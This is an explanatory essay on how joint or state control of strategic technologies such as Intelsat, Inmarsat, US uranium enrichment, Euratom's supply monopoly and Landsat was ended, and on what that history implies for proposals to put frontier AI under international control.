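# When shared or state control of strategic technologies is undone, and what that means for AI

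## What counts as unwinding control, and why does it matter for AI?

Since the Second World War, governments have kept several important technologies wholly or partly out of private hands. Many states jointly owned the satellites that carried telephone calls between continents. The United States enriched uranium in government plants, and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) gave one public agency the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for nuclear fuel. Few of these arrangements survive in their original form. Governments sold some and let others fade, and in one case the US government handed a satellite program to a company and later took it back. Some writers now propose similar arrangements for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The history of the earlier arrangements can help us judge whether such control would last as long as its designers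 need it to.

A strategic technology is one that gives whoever controls it a large military or economic advantage, or one on which a state's security depends. Internationalized control means that several states jointly own such a technology or hold binding authority over it, usually under a treaty. Nationalized control means that one state owns it or operates it directly. Ordinary regulation is neither of these. A government that licenses a private power station can close it, but it does not own the station or run it. A handoff is a transfer of control over frontier AI between companies, states or international bodies. (Some writers use the same word for people passing decisions to AI systems, which is a different subject.)

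Unwinding is the ending, sale, hollowing out or lapse of shared or state control. The term is neutral, because some unwindings were planned from the start. When the US Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) in 1992 to take over the government's enrichment business, it required the corporation to draw up a plan within two years for its own transfer to private investors, according to *Enrichment Activities*, an Energy Department account.

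### Four forms of unwinding

The most visible form is sale to investors, in which a government turns a public organization into a company and sells the shares. It is easy to see because there is a law, a date and a price. USEC's share offering in July 1998 brought the US Treasury about $1.9 billion, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. A government can sell much less than it controlled. After the sale, USEC still leased its two enrichment plants from the Energy Department and still bought uranium from dismantled Russian warheads as the government's agent.

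States that sell a jointly owned organization may also leave behind a residual body, a small intergovernmental organization that checks whether the new company meets its public service obligations. These are duties that a profit-seeking owner might otherwise drop, such as serving poor countries or carrying distress calls from ships. The residual body holds the company to these duties through a contract, the Public Services Agreement (PSA).

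Lapse in practice is harder to see, because a legal power stays in force while the people who hold it stop using it or use it only as a formality. In the case of Euratom, the Euratom Supply Agency's *Legal basis* explains that Article 52 of the treaty gives the Agency alone the right to conclude contracts for the supply of ores and nuclear fuel in the European Union. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2016) is labelled "in force". Yet World Nuclear News' *Euratom Supply Agency marks diamond anniversary* describes the contracting parties as utilities, research reactor operators, producers and traders. According to the European Commission, they must submit their contracts to the Agency to make them valid under Community law. It is debatable how much of the original monopoly this procedure preserves, and, as is typical of a lapse, there is no exact date on which the change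 happened.

Control can also fail when a state that supplies most of the money, the technology or the market withdraws, leaving the other members with an organization that can no longer do its job. None of the five cases below ended this way, but the possibility is worth including because any joint AI project among democracies would probably depend heavily on the United States. At least one proposal includes shared kill switches in the data centers in case the US tries to take over the project.

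Unlike the other forms of unwinding, renationalization reverses an earlier sale or transfer by returning a privatized activity to state ownership or management. It matters because a government that can take an activity back can recover from privatizing it at the wrong time. The US government took back Landsat, its program of satellites for observing the Earth's land surface. It had tried to privatize the program in the 1980s through a commercial operator, the Earth Observation Satellite Company (EOSAT), but a 1992 law ended the attempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Landsat 9 and the Future of the Sustainable Land Imaging Program*.

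### The five cases

| Case | What governments controlled | Who held control | From | What ended or changed it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | International communications satellites | Member states, under a treaty | 1973 (treaty in force) | Conversion into a private company, 2001 | A residual body, ITSO, that oversees public service obligations |
| Inmarsat | Satellite communications for ships, later also for aircraft | Member states, under a convention | 1979 (convention in force) | Transfer of the business to a company in 1999; full privatization by the end of 2003 | A residual body, IMSO, that oversees distress and safety communications |
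| US uranium enrichment | Enrichment plants and the sale of enrichment services | The Energy Department, then USEC | 1993 for USEC; earlier for the department | Share offering, July 1998 | Federal ownership of the plants, USEC's role in the Russian uranium purchase, a federal oversight committee |
| Euratom supply monopoly | Contracts for ores and nuclear fuel | Euratom Supply Agency | 1960 | No formal end; lapse in practice | The treaty power, and an agency that concludes contracts and monitors the market |
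| Landsat | Land-observation satellites and their images | The US government | Late 1960s | Attempted privatization in the 1980s, reversed by law in 1992 | A federal program |

The two satellite organizations are formally similar. ITSO, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, has 149 member states and no satellites of its own. It oversaw Intelsat's public duties from 2001 and has overseen SES since that satellite operator bought Intelsat in July 2025. IMSO, the International Mobile Satellite Organization, does comparable work for safety at sea. It oversees the company it came from and now also Iridium, a competing satellite operator that provides distress services.

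Some public role survived the change in all five cases in the table, but in four of them it falls well short of the original control. For example, ITSO can hold an operator to its duties toward poorly connected countries, but it does not decide what the operator builds or who buys the company. Only in the Landsat case did a government recover the activity itself. Because control came undone in all five cases, they cannot show how often that happens. Estimating that would also require studying arrangements that lasted.

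### Why plans for AI depend on how long control lasts

Private companies still control most frontier AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, observed in 2024 that they play the largest role in advancing AI capabilities, and this remains true at the end of 2026. No treaty organization owns the leading systems or directs the companies that build them, so there is not yet any shared control of AI to unwind. The historical record is therefore relevant to plans for shared control, not to an existing arrangement.

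Some of those plans borrow directly from the cases. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill takes Intelsat as his preferred model for a multinational project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than humans can. Other plans leave development with companies. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues distinguish nine broad approaches in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, which differ partly in how involved governments are and how centralized AI development becomes. Whether state or international control lasts matters a great deal to some of these approaches and hardly at all to others.

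Unwinding control matters most when that control is meant to carry the world through what is usually called the acute risk period, the time during which advanced AI could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe and no lasting safeguard exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, described what should follow this period (MIRI 2017). On its account, humanity should ultimately work out what kind of long-run future it wants. To do that well, it first needs a stable period in which to gain knowledge and better judgment. That stability isn't possible while someone might destroy everything within a few years, so the acute risk period has to end first. MIRI expected some new technology to end it, most likely one that people would develop with the help of a carefully limited AGI.

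Writers disagree about when the acute risk period would end. *Acute Risk Period*, a short entry on the LessWrong forum, defines it as all the time in which it is possible to destroy civilization, by nuclear war as well as by AI, and says it ends when humanity has spread across the stars. On MIRI's account, a single well-aimed technical project might be enough to end it. The answer affects how long an international body would have to last. Keeping one going for fifteen years would be difficult but is imaginable, while keeping one going until people settle other solar systems has no precedent.

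The condition that should follow the danger is called existential security. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape. Existential security is a state in which that risk "is low and stays low". The risk has to stay low because even a small risk adds up if it persists. *What is existential security*, an essay on Ord's account, illustrates this with Ord's figures. If the risk were 1% in every century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average before a catastrophe. If the risk began at 1% and then fell by a tenth each century (0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 90%. The essay adds that a constant risk could also be acceptable if it were tiny enough. A risk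 of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to about 1% over a trillion years.

Convergence Analysis sets a numerically looser standard, an expected time to failure of several hundreds or thousands of years. A steady 1% risk per century would meet it, because the expected time to failure would be ten thousand years, while Ord regards that level of risk as only an excellent start. The satellite organizations were short-lived by either standard. Intelsat remained an intergovernmental operator for 28 years after its treaty came into force, and Inmarsat for 20. A body with that sort of lifespan could at best be a bridge to existential security, and could not itself amount to it.

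A plan that includes such a bridge is part of what people in the field call a theory of victory. The phrase comes from warfare, and in 2024 Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock, writing for Convergence Analysis, argued that people who work on AI governance should each state theirs openly. A theory of victory consists of an endgame, which describes the secure state to be reached, and a strategy for getting there. The endgame should also leave humanity free to change its mind later, and the strategy has to be plausible and something people can act on. An unforeseen technical barrier that stopped AI progress would not count as a strategy, however welcome it might be, because nobody can act to cause it.

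Katzke and Bullock examine three candidates. Under a moratorium, states agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold and enforce the agreement through institutions with effective control over computing power. Under an "AI leviathan", one well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, enforces the limits on everyone else. Defensive acceleration means steering development so that protective uses of AI stay ahead of harmful ones. A moratorium and a leviathan both concentrate authority and depend on it lasting. Defensive acceleration depends less on lasting authority, though Katzke and Bullock doubt that profit-driven companies would steer development this way on their own.

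Katzke and Bullock also point out that people devised theories of victory for nuclear weapons. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. At the start of that period, Bertrand Russell argued that it should use its temporary lead to force other countries to disarm and to set up an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. The authority never came into being. The mutual deterrence that followed has so far prevented nuclear war, but Katzke and Bullock do not count it as existential security, because it works only as long as nuclear powers behave rationally.

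If states take control of frontier AI to buy time, that control has to outlast the danger. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* describes a global moratorium as a delay for developing better governance, better defenses and better methods of alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), after which AI development can resume. The plan works if those safeguards are ready before control ends. Otherwise, the danger returns with nothing in place to meet it, and it could be even worse than the danger the plan was meant to avoid, since chips and research may have improved in the meantime.

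Nobody knows either date in advance, and the two are connected. A strict halt to AI research also delays any safeguard that depends on advanced AI, and according to MIRI's 2017 account, the decisive safeguard did. A moratorium could therefore lengthen the period it has to cover. How much longer that period becomes depends on how far safety research can get without stronger systems to work on, which is disputed. A control need not last forever, but it has to last until a better arrangement exists to replace it. MacAskill's draft treaty is labelled interim because it can give way to such an arrangement.

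### Two ways to get the timing wrong

Premature dismantling means ending a control while the danger it guards against remains. The opposite mistake is keeping a control after the danger has gone. In its extreme form, this mistake becomes lock-in, where an arrangement can no longer be changed even if it proves harmful.

MIRI (2024) worries both about ending a halt on AI development too early and about never ending it. By 2024 it had lost most of its hope that technical work on alignment would succeed in time, and had made an international halt its main policy aim. It wrote that the halt should continue until humanity's understanding of these systems has "drastically changed" and until the systems can be kept from malicious or careless users. In a footnote, MIRI adds that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that regulators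 may have trouble telling when it has become safe to proceed.

Keeping control too long can be as serious an error as ending it too early if the control becomes permanent. Control that runs a few years too long does seem the lesser error, since it forgoes some medicine and economic growth, while ending control too early risks extinction. But Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe includes a dystopia from which there is no escape, and a permanent monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world is one of the more obvious ways to create one. Katzke and Bullock object to the leviathan in particular that if its makers got something wrong, it might be impossible to change course. So making control as hard as possible to end does not by itself make a plan safe.

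Mistakes in the older cases were easier to repair. Congress passed the law to commercialize Landsat in 1984 and repealed it in 1992, and a later statute could largely repair the damage from eight years of troubled policy. A comparable misjudgment about AI might leave no time for repair, so much depends on the exit condition, the stated test or date that must be met before a control is relaxed or ended. A date is easy to check, but it may arrive before the safeguards are ready. A safety test tracks the danger more closely, but someone has to be able to tell when it has been passed, and MIRI doubts that regulators could. MIRI attributes one way around this problem to its president, Nate Soares. Researchers would give up on building AGI from scratch and pursue the enhancement of human intelligence instead, partly because success there would be much easier to recognize.

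## How did Intelsat become a private company?

Intelsat, which MacAskill takes as his model for an AGI project, began with one member holding most of the votes. In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites. It wanted a global system quickly, partly to gain a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and partly to win influence in developing countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the interim agreements of 1964, which divided votes by expected use of the system. The US received 60.1%, and its share could never drop below 50.5% however many countries joined. The US still needed some allied support, because the most important decisions required another 12.5% of the votes. COMSAT, a private company set up under a 1962 US law, managed the satellites.

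In return, the US had promised to renegotiate. The definitive agreements took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. *Communication Breakdown?*, by the law professor Kenneth Katkin (2005), describes the resulting structure. Governments met every two years in an Assembly of Parties, where each had one vote. A Board of Governors ran the satellites and set prices, and votes there depended on ownership. Each state named a "signatory", usually its government-owned telephone company, to put up its share of the capital. A country that sent more traffic over the satellites had to own a larger share, so it invested more and gained more votes on the Board. According to the Cato Institute, the US share had fallen to roughly a quarter by about 1990, and the only other country with more than a tenth was the United Kingdom, with 13%.

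The 1973 agreements also allowed members to set up their own international satellite systems, but Article XIV(d) required them to consult Intelsat first. Intelsat could object if a system would cause it "significant economic harm". The rule was meant to stop cream-skimming, in which a rival takes the profitable routes between rich countries and leaves Intelsat with the expensive ones. Katkin doubts that Intelsat could have enforced an objection against a determined member.

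### Losing the monopoly

Intelsat faced only modest competition at first. Some countries launched domestic satellites in the 1970s, and Intelsat consented to several regional systems, beginning with Western Europe's Eutelsat in 1979. The larger challenge came from the United States, which had founded Intelsat. In November 1984 President Reagan determined that the national interest required separate international satellite systems. Two months later, all of Intelsat's 109 members except the United States supported a resolution urging members not to take part in separate systems across the Atlantic. US regulators licensed one anyway. Article XIV(d) could protect the shared monopoly only as long as the most powerful member wanted to keep it, and Intelsat never invoked the article to stop the new system.

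PanAmSat launched the first of these private American satellites in 1988. The same year, AT&T completed the first fiber-optic cable across an ocean, which hurt Intelsat's main business, telephone calls, more than the private satellites did. By 1996, Katkin reports, cables were carrying three times as many ordinary calls between the US and overseas countries as satellites. By 1999, more than 200 commercial satellites were in geostationary orbit (where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator), and only 17 belonged to Intelsat.

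Competition also made Intelsat's pricing hard to sustain. The treaty required Intelsat to charge the same price for a given service everywhere, so busy routes arguably subsidized quiet ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Intelsat provides 90 circuits on a busy route at a cost of $80 each and 10 circuits to remote islands at a cost of $180 each. A uniform price of $90 per circuit covers the total cost. A rival that serves only the busy route at the same cost can charge $85 and make a profit. If Intelsat matches that price, it has to charge the islands $85 too, and it loses money overall. If it keeps charging $90, it loses the busy-route customers whose payments covered part of the cost of serving the islands.

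Forethought gives this as one of two reasons why rich countries stopped supporting the organization. Competition forced prices down in their markets, and the uniform pricing rule passed the cuts on to poor countries, where prices would otherwise have been much higher. The other reason is the end of the Cold War, after which the US cared much less about using satellites to win support abroad. The Soviet Union joined Intelsat in 1991. But the Cold War explanation fits the later steps better than the first, because Reagan let in competitors in 1984, when the rivalry with Moscow was far from over. The end of the Cold War probably removed Washington's main reason to defend the intergovernmental structure once others attacked it.

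Intelsat was still profitable, however. In 2000, its last full year as an intergovernmental operator, it earned $504 million on revenues of $1.1 billion, according to a company announcement carried by SpaceNews. Its members were reacting to the business they expected it to lose, and many of them could still gain a good deal by selling it before that happened.

### Why rivals and members both wanted change

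Competitors' first complaint was about Intelsat's legal privileges. It paid no national taxes, and courts could not hear lawsuits against it. A court dismissed a would-be competitor's antitrust case against Intelsat and COMSAT because both were immune.

A more serious complaint was about conflicts of interest. In many countries, the telephone company that owned part of Intelsat also decided which other satellite operators could enter the market, or belonged to the ministry that did. The US House's *House Report 105-494* recounts a case from a 1997 hearing. The US Defense Department had tried to use a small satellite firm, Columbia Communications, for a link to an air base in the Azores, working through the telephone company MCI. Marconi, the Portuguese signatory, declared that only Intelsat could provide the link. As a part-owner, Marconi earned a return on Intelsat's traffic.

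Representative Thomas Bliley introduced a bill in 1997 that would have forced Intelsat to privatize. The House passed it by 403 votes to 16 the next year, but the Senate did not take it up. Bliley argued that equal competition would bring lower prices, better service and more innovation. The House report cited an estimate of $6.9 billion in benefits to consumers worldwide. The estimate came from the Satellite Users' Coalition, which had an interest in cheaper service.

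Intelsat's managers and many signatories also wanted change, but they saw the intergovernmental structure as a handicap. GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* reported that many signatories thought the duty to serve everyone at nondiscriminatory prices made it harder to compete. Intelsat's chief executive, Conny Kullman, told Congress in 1998 that major decisions required consensus among 143 members, which took time. The Board of Governors later added that Intelsat could not easily raise money from stock markets, that its deliberations were open to competitors, and that unlimited liability made its owners cautious. Owners' investment was also linked to their use of the system, so a telephone company that moved its calls to cables presumably had less reason to pay for new satellites.

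These two accounts of Intelsat are compatible. Friendly regulators could help it enter a market, while its own rules kept it from responding quickly to competitors there. Organizations with opposed commercial interests could therefore agree on privatization, though they disagreed about how far it should go.

Reform talks inside Intelsat began in 1995. GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996) describes a US proposal to cut Intelsat to about half its size and move the rest into a company in which the existing owners would hold at most 20%. A coalition of American satellite firms wanted two new companies. In March 1998 the members instead agreed to move five satellites to a single company, New Skies, which Intelsat and its members would at first own entirely. The House committee objected that this merely created another privileged competitor.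 Mechanick, a former chairman of Intelsat's Board, writes in *IPO Would Unshackle Intelsat From ORBIT Act* that the US had wanted to sell 60% of New Skies to the public at once, but gave way when the other members opposed it. Mechanick thought this was fortunate, because the sale would have come at about the time the stock market was collapsing.

### What poorer members feared

GAO found in 1996 that developing countries were the most reluctant to change Intelsat. Many regarded its services as essential and doubted that private companies would provide them. For some, Intelsat was the only link to the rest of the world. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Seeks to Privatize Global Satellite Operators* reported that countries that depended more heavily on the satellites were unenthusiastic about the American bill. Some also feared that a private operator under American law could be used to enforce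 US trade sanctions.

A US Treasury official replied that no private company had ever refused service to any country. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of being cut off, but a company that serves every country can still charge a remote one very high rates if no competitor wants the route.

The legal scholar Francis Lyall, whose work Katkin discusses, made a broader objection. Lyall distinguished a public service, which should continue even when it makes no profit, from a "service to the public", which a company normally provides only if it expects a profit. Katkin responds that the old Intelsat had never fully been a public service in this sense either, because it always charged enough to cover its costs and penalized users who did not pay. Still, covering costs across a whole network is less demanding than maximizing profit, and the treaty's uniform prices had protected poor countries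 in a way that an ordinary company would not.

The members agreed on a compromise in 1999. Intelsat would become a company, but a residual body, ITSO, would hold it to a promise of continued service and protected prices for the countries that depended on it most. The United States supported both parts of the plan.

### How one country's law set the terms

Intelsat's members had already agreed to privatize it when Congress returned to the subject. The State Department warned that legislation was unnecessary, and Representative John Dingell pointed out that the US could not simply impose its will on 143 foreign countries. In March 2000, Congress nevertheless passed the *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2000), known as the ORBIT Act.

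Congress could not rewrite a treaty on its own, but it could decide who sold satellite services in the United States. In its report on the Bliley bill, the House committee called access to the American market the "only significant leverage" the government had over Intelsat. The committee voted 37 to 8 against replacing the threat of restricting that access with a milder one.

Some of the Act's restrictions applied immediately. Until Intelsat privatized on the Act's terms, it could not offer certain "additional services", such as television broadcast directly to homes, and the US would oppose its applications for new orbital positions for those services. If Intelsat had not privatized on those terms by 1 April 2001, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite services in the US, would have to limit, deny or revoke permission for "non-core" services. These were all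 services except ordinary telephone calls and occasional television transmissions. Services that government agencies needed for security or public safety were exempt.

To meet the conditions, the new company had to be an ordinary corporation under the national law of a country that had opened its satellite market under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. It had to give up Intelsat's immunities and its preferential access to orbital positions. Signatories' representatives could not hold a majority on its board. The company also had to hold an initial public offering (a first sale of shares to the public) by about October 2001, large enough to "substantially dilute" the signatories' ownership. In exchange, privatization would end an old ban on Intelsat serving the domestic American market.

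This pressure worked because the US was much more important to Intelsat as a market than as a voter. It had one vote among more than 140 in the Assembly of Parties, but 22% of Intelsat's traffic in 1999 began or ended there. According to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), the European Commission warned in August 2000 that the Act might conflict with American trade commitments, and that the European Union would consider a WTO complaint if the US used it against European interests. Intelsat met the conditions, so the FCC never had to carry out the threat and nobody tested whether doing so would have been legal.

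It is hard to say how much the Act changed. Mechanick thought that it let the US impose its view of public ownership on the other members, but was unsure whether it had forced anything that would not have happened anyway. The members decided to privatize before the Act, which suggests that competition and their own frustration led to that decision. The Act explains more about the terms, especially the pressure to remove the old owners. Given the dispute over New Skies, the other members seem unlikely to have chosen such strict terms themselves.

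### From treaty organization to private investors

In November 2000 the Assembly unanimously approved the final plan. A holding company in Bermuda, Intelsat Ltd., would own the business, and a Delaware subsidiary would hold the American licenses. The Board had chosen the United Kingdom as a fallback in case the US licensing terms got worse. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites and nearly all its other assets and liabilities to the new company. The transfer came three and a half months after the date in the Act, but the FCC had already found the plan consistent with the law.

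The treaty amendments needed ratification by two-thirds of the members, and the 96th and last country required did not ratify until September 2004. The amendments entered into force that November, more than three years after the satellites were transferred. The ratification requirement did not delay the transfer, although such a requirement might seem to make shared control hard to undo.

At first the new company had mostly the same owners as the old organization. Signatories received shares in proportion to their investment, and they and former signatories together held 86.1% of the company on the day of the transfer. GAO found that they still held 76.6% in May 2004. Some people argued that COMSAT's stake should no longer count, because Lockheed Martin had bought COMSAT and had never been a signatory. Excluding that stake, signatories and former signatories still held 54.8%.

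The share offering was supposed to change this, but Congress and the FCC kept postponing it, partly because market conditions were poor. In March 2004 Intelsat bought four satellites over North America. Some customers used them to broadcast television directly to homes, which was one of the services the Act barred Intelsat from offering until it had diluted its ownership. The FCC initially gave it 180 days to stop. Intelsat also registered for a share offering in March but withdrew the registration in May.

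In August 2004 Intelsat announced a sale to four private investors instead. The sale would remove the old owners, but the law required a public offering, so Congress amended the Act in October to let Intelsat skip the offering if it diluted the signatories' ownership in another way. The sale closed on 28 January 2005 for $5 billion, of which $3 billion was cash and $2 billion was debt that the buyers took on. An Intelsat official said that no former signatory kept a stake, according to *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (Hecker, 2005). In April the FCC accepted that the sale satisfied the amended Act.

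### Did the market become more open?

GAO's 2004 report is the best evidence on what the ORBIT Act achieved, although it rests on interviews with only five satellite companies and six outside experts, along with government officials. All five companies said it had become easier to enter foreign markets. Most people GAO interviewed credited trade agreements and the privatization of national telephone companies. One such agreement, the WTO's on telecommunications, had 69 signatories. Only one company said the Act itself had helped. It argued that breaking the link between Intelsat and state-owned telephone companies had encouraged those companies to consider other suppliers.

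Former signatories still owned most of Intelsat when GAO did its interviews, so the report offers little evidence of what complete separation from them would achieve. Some competitors still complained of slow licensing and of rules that favored domestic operators. Others said that telephone companies stayed with Intelsat out of habit or because new equipment would be expensive. But none of the five companies knew of any attempt by Intelsat to obtain exclusive access to a market.

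Competition on price was strong by then. At a House hearing in April 2005, the head of New Skies described "substantial excess capacity, sharply falling prices" and operators cutting jobs, according to Satellite Today's *Merger Talk Dominates Hearing on ORBIT Act* (2005). Privatization was not the only cause, because private satellites and cables had been adding capacity since the late 1980s. The witnesses wanted Congress to update the ORBIT Act so that some of the competing operators could merge.

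## What happened to Intelsat's public duties after the sale?

Intelsat's members transferred their satellites to a company in July 2001 on condition that it kept to the PSA. The contract commits the company to three Core Principles, according to ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). It must maintain global connectivity and coverage, so that any country or territory can connect with any other. It must keep serving its "lifeline" customers, in the poorer countries that depended on it most. It must give users access without discrimination. The company may charge for these services, because the treaty asks for service "on a commercial basis".

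ITSO depends on the company for the information and money it needs to check that these duties are met. The PSA requires the company to send reports showing its compliance and, after an initial period, to pay for ITSO's budget. Either side can take a disagreement to arbitration.

Lifeline customers at first had further protection under the Lifeline Connectivity Obligations (LCO) contract. ITSO reviewed customers' petitions to join it and helped them in disputes with Intelsat. The contract had ended by about 2022, according to ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025). The PSA still contains the general duty to serve these customers.

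### Who holds the orbital positions?

A communications satellite needs a position in orbit and the right to use certain radio frequencies there. Governments register both with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Intelsat had built up a valuable set of positions, partly because its members let it take priority over their own national satellite systems. ITSO calls these positions and frequencies the Parties' Common Heritage.

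Two governments hold the registrations on behalf of all the members. The United States is responsible for most of the frequencies, and the United Kingdom for a smaller group used mainly for broadcasting. Both license the frequencies to the company. The treaty requires the two governments to report to ITSO at least once a year and to consult it on certain filings, but ITSO cannot block a filing. Under the procedure described in ITSO's *DG Contribution on Updates to the Recommendations from the Working Group* (2025), ITSO has thirty days to raise concerns and can then ask for a meeting, after which the government concerned decides.

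### Why did Intelsat stop paying?

For its first twelve years, ITSO had a guaranteed income from an annuity fund that the members set up at privatization. ITSO started with $1.3 million in 2001, according to its *Informe de la Directora General sobre el Convenio de Financiamiento* (2026), and by 2019 its funding had grown to about $1.8 million a year. Even the 2019 figure is small for a company of Intelsat's size, at less than 0.2% of Intelsat's revenue in 2000.

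ITSO's members decided in 2012 that it should continue, so from 2013 the company had to pay for it directly. The PSA set no amount but required ITSO's Director General and the company's chief executive to negotiate in good faith, based on ITSO's spending in the first twelve years. This worked for six years, with two three-year agreements that matched the budgets ITSO's members had approved.

In July 2019 Intelsat cut the funding drastically, and talks about the next two years failed. ITSO describes this as a cut in one document and a refusal to pay in another. In 2025 ITSO wrote that it still did not know why Intelsat had lost interest in cooperating.

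In court, Intelsat denied some of ITSO's claims and said it did not have to fund expensive trips to the World Economic Forum in Davos (Forrester, *Intelsat vs ITSO court hearing delayed*, 2020). *Busy bankruptcy court for Intelsat* (Advanced Television, 2020) also mentions "other unwarranted expenses". This complaint deserves some weight, because an organization that spends another's money has less reason to be careful with it, and a duty to negotiate in good faith presumably allows the payer to question the bills. But it can't explain the whole dispute, because Intelsat was also withholding data about its own performance.

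ITSO began arbitration at the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in November 2019, seeking the money and the data. The ICC issued an interim order against Intelsat in March 2020, according to Space Intel Report. On 13 May 2020, Intelsat filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes its debts under court supervision. The filing suspended the arbitration. ITSO asked the bankruptcy court to let the arbitration continue, but the court postponed the matter more than once, and the two sides eventually made a series of short-term settlements. ITSO believes it would have won, but no arbitrator gave a final ruling on whether Intelsat had broken the PSA.

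The arbitration used up the PSA's Contingency Fund, which was all the money ITSO had for legal disputes. The fund was originally $500,000 and later about $620,000. The contract allowed only one replenishment, which ITSO had already used. During 2021 and 2022 ITSO was so short of money that some members voluntarily contributed about $111,000 to keep it running. The Director General at the time told them that Intelsat would pay them back, but it never did.

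Intelsat emerged from Chapter 11 in February 2022, according to Advanced Television's *Intelsat bankruptcy* (2024), but its relations with ITSO did not recover. In July 2025 Intelsat agreed to pay $850,000 for the coming year, plus $149,000 toward the members' next Assembly. ITSO's approved budget was $1.355 million. ITSO complained that Intelsat had negotiated on a "take it or leave it" basis and then missed the first payment.

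### What could ITSO still check?

In 2006 Intelsat agreed that its reports to ITSO should include its network plans, customers, revenue and quality of service. It later stopped supplying some of this information. In its 2025 annual report, ITSO wrote that it "was unable to assess" whether Intelsat had fully met its public service obligations that year.

Intelsat may have met all its duties, but ITSO's main purpose is to check whether it has, and 24 years after privatization ITSO could not do so. Its members had faced a similar problem at their Assembly in June 2022, when they worried that they might be losing some of the Common Heritage positions and lacked timely information from Intelsat about them.

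ITSO could do little about this. The PSA contains no penalties for poor performance, and any change to it needs the company's consent. ITSO could no longer afford to return to arbitration, and its main source of funds was the company it wanted to take there. The founders had foreseen disputes and set money aside for one, but they seem not to have planned for a company willing to wait until the money ran out.

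### Could a bankrupt company drop its duties?

During its bankruptcy, Intelsat raised the possibility of escaping the PSA altogether. US law lets a bankrupt company, with the court's approval, reject an "executory contract". Most courts define this as a contract under which both sides still have duties so substantial that a serious failure by either would release the other. For example, two years into a five-year maintenance contract, a company still owes three years of payments and the contractor owes three years of repairs, so if either stops, the other can stop too. A company that rejects such a contract no longer has to perform it, and the other side is left with an unsecured claim for damages. Such a claim would have been a poor substitute for ITSO, whose members wanted continued service more than money.

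Intelsat asserted that the PSA was an executory contract but never rejected it. In ITSO's *Análisis jurídico* (2026), ITSO's outside legal adviser argues that the PSA is not executory. The adviser's simplest argument is that ITSO would still have to carry out its supervisory duties under the treaty if Intelsat failed to perform, so the PSA does not meet the usual test for an executory contract.

The adviser also argues that the PSA is not an ordinary commercial contract. The governments of 143 countries settled its terms through a political process, and Conny Kullman signed it for both sides, as head of the old organization and as chief executive of the new company. The agreement has no termination clause and ends only if ITSO's members end the treaty.

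The first argument seems the better one, although a court might reply that ITSO's continuing duties come from the treaty and not from the contract. The claim that the PSA is not an ordinary contract creates difficulties for ITSO itself. The adviser bases it partly on the company giving ITSO nothing of value in return, but ITSO, in its annual report, describes the company's public service as given in exchange for the satellites and orbital positions it received. Arbitration also normally requires both sides to have agreed to it, so ITSO has reasons not to argue too hard that there was no real agreement. The adviser answers that the PSA is fully binding anyway because it was created under a treaty. No court has decided the question.

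An amendment to the treaty may have protected ITSO better than these arguments. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2018) records that the members approved it in Paris in March 2007, but it took effect only in January 2017. It applies if Intelsat, or a later user of the Common Heritage frequencies, gives them up, misuses them or declares bankruptcy. The American and British governments may then authorize a company to use those frequencies only if it has signed a public services agreement, according to ITSO's *About us*.

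If Intelsat had rejected the PSA in 2020, the amendment would apparently have required the two governments to withhold these frequencies until Intelsat signed another agreement. Losing them would have cost a satellite operator far more than ITSO's budget. This could be one reason Intelsat never carried out its threat, though that is conjecture. The amendment did not help with the more ordinary problem that Intelsat kept the PSA in force but paid and reported less than ITSO thought the agreement required.

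### A new owner

Luxembourg-based SES completed its purchase of Intelsat on 17 July 2025. In 2024, ITSO had told the FCC that a stronger company might serve the Core Principles better, but only with adequate funding for ITSO and firm assurances that the conditions in Intelsat's licenses would stay. The FCC approved the sale in July 2025 and found that it changed neither those conditions nor Intelsat's obligations under the PSA, according to ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre la adquisición de Intelsat por SES* (2026). To protect US interests, a committee of government agencies dropped any objection to the sale on condition that SES comply with a new national security agreement.

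It is less clear whether the duties bind SES itself. ITSO says they do, because the PSA also applies to Intelsat's successors. But Télé Satellite et Numérique's *ITSO : la France défend la couverture satellitaire de l'outre-mer* reports that under American law the duties now bind only the Intelsat subsidiary. The FCC's finding, which refers to Intelsat's obligations, fits this narrower reading at least as well. The difference could matter if SES moved satellites or customers from Intelsat to another part of the group. As of October 2025, the United Kingdom had still not confirmed that a new owner would be fully bound.

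SES has been easier to work with so far. In December 2025 it replaced Intelsat's last funding agreement with one under which it pays ITSO $1.2 million a year through fiscal 2028, up from $850,000. ITSO can again plan more than a year ahead. The payment is still less than ITSO received in 2001, even before adjusting for inflation, and it does not refill the Contingency Fund. ITSO would therefore have trouble paying for another arbitration if relations with SES worsened.

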